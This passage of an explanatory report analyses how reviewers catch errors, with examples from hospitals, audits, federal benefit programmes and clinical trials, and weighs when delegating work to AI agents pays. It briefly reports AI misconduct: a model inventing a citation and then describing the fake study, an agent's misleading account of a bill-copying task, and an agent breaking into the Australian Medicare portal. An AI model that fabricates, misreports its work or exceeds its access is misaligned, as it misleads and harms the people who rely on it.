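Low dependence means that the second checker automatically repeats the first one's failure one time in 20 and otherwise works independently. Under moderate dependence this happens one time in seven, and under high dependence one time in two. A more careful checker can't bring the failure rate below these levels. Under high dependence, a checker who is ten times as reliable lowers it only from 50.5% to 50.05%, whereas rearranging the work so that dependence is low cuts it to 6%.

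Panko's 1999 experiment provides a rough test of these formulas. Individuals missed 37% of the errors, so three independent inspectors would have missed about 5%. Teams of three missed 17%, which is what the high-dependence formula predicts if it applies to both the second and third inspector. One match is weak evidence, but it suggests the formulas are not absurdly pessimistic for office work.

Inspectors can overlap this much without influencing each other. Suppose they work separately, and each finds 95% of the easy errors and 31% of the hard ones. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, one inspector will find 63% on average and three will find 84%, close to the real teams' 83%. Adding inspectors helps less when some errors are hard for everyone.

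The fixed levels are crude, and Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh object in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* that they often lack an explicit cause. The NRC's newer method, which Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, has analysts assess how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task. The failure may leave less time, or the two tasks may rely on the same mistaken understanding or compete for the same staff or tools.

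Mistaken understanding is probably the most relevant of these to office work. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) traces dependence between tasks to a mindset that carries over from one to the next until new information changes it. It also explains SPAR-H's rule for repeated checks, which assigns a second checker at least moderate dependence and a further one at least high dependence. The rule is meant for checkers who look over the worker's shoulder, especially if the two know and trust each other and the check has no form to fill in.

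Hospitals provide the most evidence on how second checks work in practice, and it is discouraging. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) summarises a study of children's wards by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses made the required double checks more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were independent for only 1% of doses. Mandatory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, errors fell slightly, perhaps because the nurses had a reason to check.

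*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison in which wards had 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. The second checker removed about 29% of the errors that a single check left, about half of what a reviewer with a 60% detection rate should remove.

Stress can make double-checking almost useless. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing a medicine were still correctable when nurses double-checked it, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. In the less urgent simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, between 55% and 63% of staff spotted errors such as a documented allergy or an expired drug, but the typical participant carried out only one of the seven parts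 of the double check.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of an independent check, as *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* also warns. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) found similar problems at a British nuclear operator, where checks had become habitual, staff assumed that the other person would spot any error, and people hesitated to challenge someone senior. Human Reliability describes a site that kept adding checkers until seven people were checking the same thing together, though it says the number may have been exaggerated as the story was retold.

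A check also depends on what the second person sees first. Asking a colleague "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" suggests the answer, whereas asking them to read the label and say what it is does not. A manager who reads an agent's summary before looking at its sources has likewise been given an answer to confirm. The agent's account of the bill-copying task, for example, would have led a reviewer to expect real figures.

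One remedy from the chemical industry is to make the checker record something from each item. Henderson and Cross, quoted by Human Reliability, suggest that operators record a unique identifier from every container before emptying it into a reactor, because a common failure is to check only some of the containers. A reviewer of an AI-written report could similarly record the source passage that supports each claim. This is slow, but the reviewer couldn't do it for an invented source without also inventing a passage.

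Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work separately also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, which suggests that the 10 on the second list are about half of the total, or about 20 errors in all. Together they found 16, so about 4 are left. If both tend to miss the same hard errors, the real number is higher.

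### Rare errors are easier to miss

The formula p × (1 − d) uses a fixed detection rate, but reviewers tend to find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers missed errors at these rates, a fiftyfold fall in the error rate, from 50% of items to 1%, would reduce missed errors only about twelvefold, from 3.5% of items to 0.3%.

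A new, more accurate agent still leaves fewer errors after review, but the improvement is smaller than its error rate suggests. Reviewers will also find fewer of its errors than their past records would lead you to expect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people mostly remain able to tell them from other items, but they demand more evidence before reporting one and may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists, airport screeners and novices all show the effect.

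Feedback seems to make the effect stronger. In several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues review, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. After a long run of correct "nothing here" decisions, they apparently came to expect nothing. In another experiment, on breast-screening images, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them report too many. Office reviewers seldom get feedback on every item, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. But a manager who approves a hundred reports without a complaint has received similar feedback.

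Applying these results to text also requires deciding whether one search covers a single claim or a whole report. If 1% to 4% of claims contain an error, someone checking claims one by one rarely encounters one. But between 39% and 87% of 50-claim drafts would contain at least one error, so someone looking for any error in a whole report should expect to find one fairly often. It isn't clear which expectation determines how hard a reviewer looks.

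Many attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results.

Planting known targets worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 extra displays and told students afterwards whether each contained a T, the students found more of the real Ts with hardly any more false alarms. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that no T was present. The results were similar whether the extra displays came together or were spread through the session.

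The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew people's attention to similar shapes but didn't lead them to inspect more items. An organisation that planted invented references in an agent's reports might therefore help its reviewers spot invented references but not wrong conclusions.

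*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases in a breast-screening task didn't improve detection over having two people screen. Planted errors do let an organisation measure each reviewer's detection rate, though, because it knows where the errors are. Airports do this by projecting fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags. Someone must also remove every planted error before the work goes out.

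### Trust in automated work

A reviewer may also check work less carefully because a machine did it. Suppose an employee errs on 3% of items and a colleague finds 60% of the errors. An agent then takes over and errs on 1.5% of items, but the colleague comes to trust it and finds 20% of its errors. In both cases, 1.2% of items still contain an error after review, so the drop in detection has cancelled the gain in accuracy.

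Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Human Reliability summarises a review by McMullan and colleagues of nine studies of two-person checking outside healthcare. In three of them, which simulated chemical manufacturing, pairs cross-checked an automated system less than people working alone and noticed fewer of its failures. Two aviation studies found no significant difference. The evidence that pairs do worse is weak, because the groups were small and most participants were students, but none of the nine studies gives much reason to expect a second person to correct the first one's trust in a machine.

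Trusting a machine can make finished work worse. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors* cites a study in which students who used a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than students who didn't, because they often accepted its bad advice.

Oliveira and colleagues found that people also judge AI answers partly by how well written they are. Fluent writing was once a rough sign that the writer had taken care, but in text from a language model it is a very weak sign of accuracy. A reviewer who has learned to read polished prose quickly will therefore miss more errors.

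Human Reliability's own article shows that this can happen even to someone who knows the subject. The author used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find and summarise research on checking, and an earlier version of the article cited a paper that Claude had invented, complete with journal, volume and page numbers. When the author asked about the study's method and results, Claude supplied a detailed summary. This second check relied on the system that had made the error, so dependence was complete. A reader who couldn't find the paper reported the error. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made a similar check when they obtained copies of nonexistent opinions from ChatGPT. The invented citation is also a reason to check the article's other summaries against the original studies.

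### AI reviewers

AI systems can review far more work than people can, and they don't need to stop after an hour. But a high detection rate in a test may not carry over to real errors. One example comes from automatic spreadsheet checkers, which are much simpler than language models. In a study that planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet, the two best programs found 80% and 84% of them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors* tested two checkers on errors that students had made naturally. Five testers, who knew where the errors were, ran both programs and judged whether each error had been usefully flagged. The programs succeeded in five out of 970 opportunities, or 0.5%.

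Planted errors tend to be the kind that a program can recognise, such as a number stored as text. Most of the natural errors were faulty plans, which left nothing unusual in the cell for a program to detect. The test also left out the programs' mapping features, which were useful in the audit by Powell and colleagues, so 0.5% understates what the software could do. Language models can read the task description and might notice a faulty plan, but a vendor's claim that an AI reviewer finds 90% of errors means little until the reviewer has been tested on natural errors.

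False alarms also matter. The most sensitive reference checker that Badalova and Mayr tested found 32 of 33 problems but flagged half of the sound references. If a person has to investigate every flag, they will spend most of their time on sound references. Real problems will be rare among the flags, so the low-prevalence effect could recur at this stage of review.

The larger concern is dependence between checkers, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors. If two checkers are equally likely to fail, low, moderate and high dependence are equivalent to correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5 between their failures. On this scale, the correlations that LeGris and colleagues found in their puzzle study would put two models at roughly high dependence or higher, and a person and a model between moderate and high. The comparison is rough, because correlations between success rates exaggerate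 how often single attempts fail together, and because solving a puzzle differs from reviewing someone else's solution. The ranking, with two models more dependent than a person and a model, is probably more reliable than the values.

A reviewer that generally misses fewer errors can still miss more of a particular agent's errors than a weaker reviewer would, if its failures depend strongly enough on the agent's. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of claims. An AI reviewer would miss 10% of those errors if its failures were independent of the agent's, but with high dependence it misses 55%, which leaves 0.55% of all claims wrong. A human reviewer would miss 40% if independent and misses 43% with low dependence, which leaves 0.43% wrong.

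*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that choosing a reviewer from another developer should help, though some of the benefit may be lost as models improve if the best ones increasingly fail on the same questions. Giving the reviewer different information may help more. A model that receives the original question and the agent's sources, but not the agent's answer, can't adopt the agent's reasoning. Someone can then compare the two answers and examine only the differences, as with the ultrasound reports.

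### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Some checks, such as software tests, don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. A program either returns the expected result or it doesn't, and repeating the test gives the same outcome. Software companies rely heavily on such checks. Panko estimates that testing and inspection together remove roughly 90% of the errors in a program before delivery. But testing took 27% to 34% of development resources in one study of 84 projects, and Microsoft's teams later reported spending 40% to 60% of their working time on it.

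A test needs a correct answer to compare with, and it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For a complex spreadsheet, getting that answer may require building a second spreadsheet. Tests can also contain the same error as the program. If an agent misreads the instructions and writes both, the program will pass.

A machine-checked proof covers every input within its stated limits. The author writes a logical argument that a program has some property, and a small checking program verifies each step. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether the author is careful, tired or an AI. It catches practically 100% of errors that would make the stated property false, and this rate doesn't fall as errors become rarer.

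Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Unlike in ordinary review, the AI does the slow part, and people don't have to trust it because a computer can check the proofs.

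People who rely on a proof still have to trust the statement it proves. One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs are no larger than a set size. It doesn't show that the programs calculate the right result, or what happens with larger inputs. In Reason's terms, a proof can rule out errors in carrying out a plan, but a person still has to judge whether the plan was right, and the spreadsheet reviewers did worst at that task.

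Most office work can't be formally proved correct, but programs can check parts of it. They can confirm that a column adds up, that an invoice matches an order, or that a cited article exists. Looking up every reference would have exposed the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*. Someone still has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim.

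## The error levels organisations accept

No review finds every error, so anyone who uses reviewed work has to accept some. The tolerated error level is the rate of escaped errors that an organisation accepts. Some organisations write a limit into a law, a standard or a study protocol. Others show what they accept by continuing to work at a particular error rate, which can be far above any written limit.

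Whether an AI agent's error rate seems acceptable can depend on whether it is compared with the official limit or with current performance. US states administer SNAP, the federal food-assistance program. USDA (2026), which oversees the program, reports that payment errors came to 10.62% of benefits in fiscal 2025, while the limit set by Congress is 6%. An agent with an error rate of 8% would exceed that limit but still do better than the states do now.

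### Federal payments

The U.S. Code limits improper payments, which are payments the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. An agency complies only if its improper payment rate is below 10% in every program for which it publishes an estimate. The rate is measured in dollars, so one wrong payment of $10,000 counts as much as a hundred wrong payments of $100. Agencies estimate the rates statistically, and count a payment as improper if they lack the documents to tell whether it was proper.

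Improper payments came to about $186 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Improper Payments* by GAO, Congress's audit office. Of the 64 programs with estimates, 19 had rates of at least 10%. The rate for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, was 32.7%. That rate has been 23% or higher every year for 21 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2026), so the government accepts that level in practice, whatever the law requires.

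These rates don't measure how often officials make mistakes. They include fraud by claimants, and about 12% of the total consists of payments that nobody could verify or that went to the right people but broke a rule.

An agency that exceeds its limit mainly has to do more reporting. The U.S. Code's *Compliance* section requires the agency to send Congress a plan after one year of noncompliance, with milestones and a senior official accountable for them. After two years in a row, the agency must propose further measures to the White House budget office, which can direct it to spend more on compliance. After three, it must propose changes to the law or, if those wouldn't be enough, describe what it is doing to comply and by when. After four, it must report on what it has tried and set a date for compliance. None of these steps stops the payments. Twelve of the 24 largest agencies fully complied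 in 2024, the same number as in 2012 under an earlier law.

Compliance with a limit on the error rate is also a poor guide to the size of the losses. Medicaid and the two largest Medicare programs all had rates between 6% and 7%, well within the legal limit, but together they accounted for nearly half of all improper payments. The Foster Grandparent Program exceeded the limit with a rate of 23.6%, but it is far too small to be among the programs with large losses.

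### Food assistance

SNAP has a stricter limit and a more thorough review. State staff recheck a random sample of cases and interview the households again. In fiscal 2023, states reviewed 45,467 cases, out of 22.2 million households, and federal staff then rechecked about a third of those (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*). In 2026, a discrepancy of up to $58 a month for an eligible household doesn't count as an error.

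The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. The 2025 rate consists of 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid, according to CBPP (2026), a policy research group. Refusing an eligible applicant doesn't count towards the rate. A state could therefore lower its error rate by turning away doubtful cases, much as a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer.

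Until now, the federal government has paid for all the benefits, so a state's errors cost the state little. Under a 2025 law, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost themselves from October 2027:

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first two years, states with error rates of 13.33% or above pay nothing, so a state at 13.2% would pay the maximum while a state at 13.4% would be exempt.

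The amount a state must pay rises in large steps. For a state that distributes $1 billion in benefits, a rise in the error rate from 7.9% to 8.1% means about $2 million more in errors and $50 million more to pay. The sample is too small to measure such differences. Bauer and Schanzenbach find that a typical 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle steps. They calculate that California's 2023 rate was close enough to the exemption threshold that chance alone would have given the state a 52% probability of paying nothing and a 47.5% probability of paying 15%, or more than $2 billion.

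An older penalty, still in force, handles this uncertainty better because it applies only if the lower end of a state's confidence interval exceeds 105% of the national error rate for two years in a row. But its limit is relative, so a state can avoid the penalty by being no worse than the others, even if all of them are getting worse. A company that judges its AI agent only against current staff also sets a relative limit.

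### Accepting work from a sample

SNAP reviewers use a sample to estimate a rate, but in acceptance sampling a buyer or manager uses a sample to decide whether to accept a whole batch. One plan is to inspect 125 items at random and accept the batch if three or fewer are bad. A batch with 1% bad items passes about 96% of the time, and a batch with 3% bad items passes about 48% of the time.

The inspector needs to reject most bad batches, not find every error. An accepted batch of 10,000 records with a 1% error rate contains about 100 errors, which the plan allows. The buyer decides separately what to do with rejected batches, and may send them back or pay for someone to check every item.

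The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every bad item they check. If they notice only 60% of them, a batch with 3% bad items looks like one with 1.8% and passes about 81% of the time. An organisation that samples an agent's work should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate before trusting the result.

Auditors use a similar method to decide how far to rely on a company's safeguards, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. They sample payments and count those that broke the rule, called deviations. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company audits, says the auditor should first choose a tolerable rate of deviation. It suggests 5% or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if other evidence supports the conclusion.

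Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms. The five that gave numbers used tolerable rates of 5% to 10% and almost always planned on finding no deviations in the sample, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. If a safeguard fails 10% of the time, the probability that 22 items are all clean is 0.9^22, or about 10%, so a clean sample gives the auditor 90% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 59 clean items.

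The table shows how often work with different true error rates would pass each test.

| True rate | 125 items, up to 3 bad | 59 items, none bad | 22 items, none bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| 3% | 48% | 17% | 51% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |

A tolerable rate of 5% is therefore stricter than it sounds. A safeguard that fails 3% of the time is within the limit but would fail the 59-item test about five times in six. The larger sample in the first column separates good work from bad more reliably, passing nearly all batches with a 1% error rate and stopping most of those with 5%.

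When auditors find a deviation, they can test more items, look for another safeguard that covers the same risk, or stop relying on the safeguard and check more of the underlying transactions. Two firms in the survey allowed auditors to double the sample and accept the safeguard if they found no further deviations. With a first sample of 59, allowing this after one deviation raises the chance of passing from 55% to about 73% for a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, but barely changes it for one that fails 5% of the time. Another firm said it rarely extends a sample because more deviations usually turn up.

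The 5% refers to deviations, such as payments made without the required approval. Such a payment may still be correct, so under AS 2315, wrong amounts are expected to be rarer than deviations. The 5% therefore doesn't mean that auditors accept errors in one payment out of 20.

Auditors also make errors. PCAOB inspectors look for audits in which the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that these made up 26% of inspected Big Four audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still 34% and 33%. Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

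The latest inspection results may overstate how much audits have improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to 17%, and notes that the regulator published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but has not explained this one. The number of deficient audits fell from about 50 to 20 with almost the same number inspected, which is too large a change to be chance, but it could reflect a different choice of audits or more lenient inspectors. A company that tracks an agent's error rate through its own reviewers has the same problem, because a lower rate may only mean that the reviewers have become less strict.

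### Clinical-trial databases

Limits for clinical-trial data are much lower, though US regulations don't set a limit. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a guide from the Society for Clinical Data Management, says each organisation chooses its own. A common limit is 50 errors per 10,000 fields, or 0.5%. Many organisations allow 0 to 10 errors per 10,000 critical fields, which determine the trial's main findings on safety and effectiveness, and 20 to 100 per 10,000 other fields.

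To measure the error rate, a reviewer compares the database with the forms that staff filled in for each patient. Two common sample sizes are a tenth of the patients and one more than the square root of the number of patients, so a trial with 400 patients would have 40 or 21 reviewed. The guide recommends checking every critical field instead of sampling. The rate also depends on which fields are counted. If software fills in half the fields automatically, including them halves the error rate, even though no errors have been corrected.

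Trials can meet the usual limit of 0.5%, or 50 errors per 10,000 fields. Audits described in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* found 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields across four trials. The auditors compared the database with the original patient records, which is a harder test than comparing it with the forms.

Whether a database passes can depend on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the forms can't reveal a value that someone copied wrongly from the patient's record onto the form. Garza and colleagues found an average error rate of 6.57% for extracting data from medical records, so a database could match its forms almost perfectly and still contain more than ten times as many errors as the limit allows. An AI agent's report can also pass despite such errors if the reviewer checks it against the agent's notes instead of the sources.

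Researchers tolerate far more errors in observational studies than in clinical trials. *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data* describes audits of seven HIV clinics that supplied ordinary patient data for research. At most of them, over 10% of the entries for drug regimens and dates were wrong. According to the paper, such rates would trigger strict intervention in a trial. Some clinics had thrown away the original laboratory reports for lack of space, so nobody could correct the entries based on them.

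Some trials also write down a loose limit. The protocol of an Australian trial, *Effectiveness of a physiotherapist-led triage and treatment service on WAITing time*, allows up to 10% of manually entered survey data to be wrong. A second person checks a tenth of the data and corrects any errors. If more than 10% of that sample is wrong, they check another tenth with a limit of 9%, and the limit drops by another percentage point after each further failure. If the samples don't overlap, ten failures in a row would mean that someone had checked all the data. This rule limits extensive checking to bad data, and it would be easy to apply to an agent's work.

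A low error rate can still produce many errors. The National Academies' *Final Comments* estimates that a year-long trial with 2,000 patients has about ten million opportunities for error, because staff handle each data point several times. Even one error per 1,000 opportunities would result in 10,000 errors.

### What companies allow AI agents to do

Companies that use AI agents also have to decide whether a person must approve an agent's actions. In an August 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year. In VentureBeat's July survey, the figure was 75% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

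Sampling error probably doesn't explain the drop. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. If the July survey had at least 26 such respondents, a 19-point drop would be larger than chance normally produces. A change in the mix of job titles doesn't explain it either. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases, but within that group the share fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

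Still, the difference between the surveys probably reflects who answered, rather than a fifth of companies changing their minds in a month. Each survey had a different, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt tools that quickly, so the two groups most likely worked at different kinds of organisation. The August answers are more useful as a snapshot than as evidence of a trend. Among organisations with agents, 32% already allowed some low-risk changes without human review, 24% were working towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

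Among respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed in the past year. This figure is a poor measure of how reliable the tests are because it counts organisations rather than releases. A company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as a company with 50.

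None of these answers includes an acceptable error rate. A company that requires approval for every change has decided who looks for errors, but it has not set a limit of zero, because its reviewers will miss some. The legal benchmark that gives a task no credit after one material fabrication comes closer to a written limit for AI work, but it determines a score, not what a law firm may send to a client.

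### Why the limits differ

In principle, an organisation should tighten its limit until preventing one more error would cost more than the error itself, and that point can be far from zero errors. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that SNAP's reviews cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 per case. Reviewing all 22.2 million households that thoroughly would cost about $49 billion, nearly five times the $10.1 billion in payment errors. This explains why nobody aims for zero errors, but it doesn't justify a rate of 10.62%, because cheaper checks could surely find some of them.

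AS 2315 makes the same argument for auditing. It justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion. Trial organisers allow fewer errors in critical fields than in others because a wrong value in a critical field is more likely to change the result.

Delay also does harm. Early in the pandemic, some US agencies paid out emergency money quickly by not first checking who the applicants were. The Congressional Research Service puts fraud in pandemic relief at more than $300 billion. Some people who needed the money could not have waited for slower checks, but the total shows how expensive skipping checks can be.

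The error level an organisation accepts also depends on who bears the loss. A state that pays none of the benefits has little financial reason to spend its own money on preventing errors, which is presumably why Congress chose to charge states. A company has a similarly weak incentive if its customers bear the losses from its agent's mistakes. The error level it accepts may suit the company but be too high for everyone else.

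### When delegation pays

The same reasoning applies to the choice between a person and an agent. For each option, the total cost is:

cost of doing the work + cost of review + (escaped errors × loss per error)

Delegation is worthwhile when this total is lower for the agent. Suppose a company has 10,000 records to process. A person with a 1% error rate and no reviewer leaves 100 errors. An agent with a 3% error rate makes 300 errors. Review that catches 60% of them leaves 120, and review that catches 80% leaves 60. The agent's work is more accurate than the person's if review catches more than two thirds of its errors.

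Suppose the person costs $10,000 and the agent $1,000. A review that catches 60% of errors costs $4,000, and one that catches 80% costs $7,000. These prices are invented, but the pattern holds at many other prices.

| Option | Escaped errors | Total at $10 per error | Total at $100 per error | Total at $1,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no review | 300 | **$4,000** | $31,000 | $301,000 |
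| Agent, 60% caught | 120 | $6,200 | $17,000 | $125,000 |
| Agent, 80% caught | 60 | $8,600 | **$14,000** | $68,000 |
| Person, no review | 100 | $11,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| Person, 80% caught | 20 | $17,200 | $19,000 | **$37,000** |

The cheapest option depends on the loss per error. At $10 per error, it is the agent without review, and the company should accept an error rate of 3%. At $100, it is the agent with the better review, which leaves 0.6% of records wrong. At $1,000, it is the person with the better review, which leaves 0.2% wrong. The same company could reasonably tolerate 15 times as many errors in one task as in another.

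The table also shows why the usual comparison between an unreviewed person and a reviewed agent can mislead. At $1,000 per error, the agent with the better review is $42,000 better than the unreviewed person but $31,000 worse than the reviewed person. An organisation willing to pay for review should consider reviewing the person's work too.

Adding a second reviewer could reverse the result again. If the second reviewer costs the same and catches 80% of the errors the first missed, the total cost at $1,000 per error is $27,000 for the agent and $28,000 for the person. But if the two reviewers have what safety engineers call high dependence, the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, and the total is $51,000 for the agent and $36,000 for the person. At these prices, when errors are costly, the agent is worth using only if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same ones.

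Reviewers may also catch an agent's errors at a different rate from a person's, and false alarms add to their work. A company can measure most of this in a trial on a few hundred records that someone has already checked carefully.

People feel that agents need a stricter limit partly because agents handle more work. The headline of a 2026 PYMNTS opinion piece by an executive at a payments software company, *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems a Day*, implies 10,000 actions a day. A clerk who handles 100 records a day with the same error rate creates one problem a day. But a hundred such clerks would also create 100 problems a day, so volume is a reason for a stricter limit only if the agent does more work than the staff did, or if the company has dismissed the people who would have fixed the problems.

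Customers may also react more strongly to an agent's errors. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the parenting chatbot suggests that a strange error can lose a company more business than an ordinary one. If so, the calculation should use a higher loss per error for the agent. The experiment didn't test whether people demand a lower error rate from AI than from humans.

### When one error can be ruinous

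The formula uses an average loss, which works only if the organisation survives long enough for losses to average out. Suppose the agent with the better review also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per batch of making a $5 million error that a person would never make, such as sending a large payment to a fraudster. This adds $5,000 to the average cost of a batch. At $100 per ordinary error, the agent is still cheaper on average than the unreviewed person, but by $1,000 instead of $6,000.

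If the company processes one batch a week, it has a 5% chance of losing the $5 million within a year and a 41% chance within ten years. A large bank could absorb the loss, but a company with $3 million in reserves could not, and would be foolish to take the risk for an average saving of about $50,000 a year.

Inspecting a random sample offers little protection against such errors, because the sample is unlikely to include one and the usual sampling plans count a misspelled name and a mistaken $5 million payment as one bad item each. Under the auditing standard AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which sampling would be too risky, such as one that could by itself exceed the amount of error they can tolerate. All six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed required or encouraged this.

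A company can apply the same rule to an agent by having a person approve every payment above a certain amount and check a sample of the rest. Review then takes little time, as long as there are few large payments. The company also needs to limit the agent's total payments per day, because an agent that misreads one instruction can make a thousand wrong payments, each below the threshold. Neither rule would stop an agent from breaking into another organisation's computer system, as happened with the Australian Medicare portal. That risk depends on the agent's permissions and access, so the company has to limit them before the agent starts work.
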